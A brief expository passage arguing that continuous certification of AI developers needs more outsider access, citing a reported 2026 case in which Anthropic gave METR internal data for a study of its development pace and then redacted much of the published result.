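Continuous certification would also require far more access than outsiders usually have. In 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR internal data and let it interview Anthropic researchers for a study of how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted much of the published version, and that McCandlish accepted this made METR's work harder for others to check.
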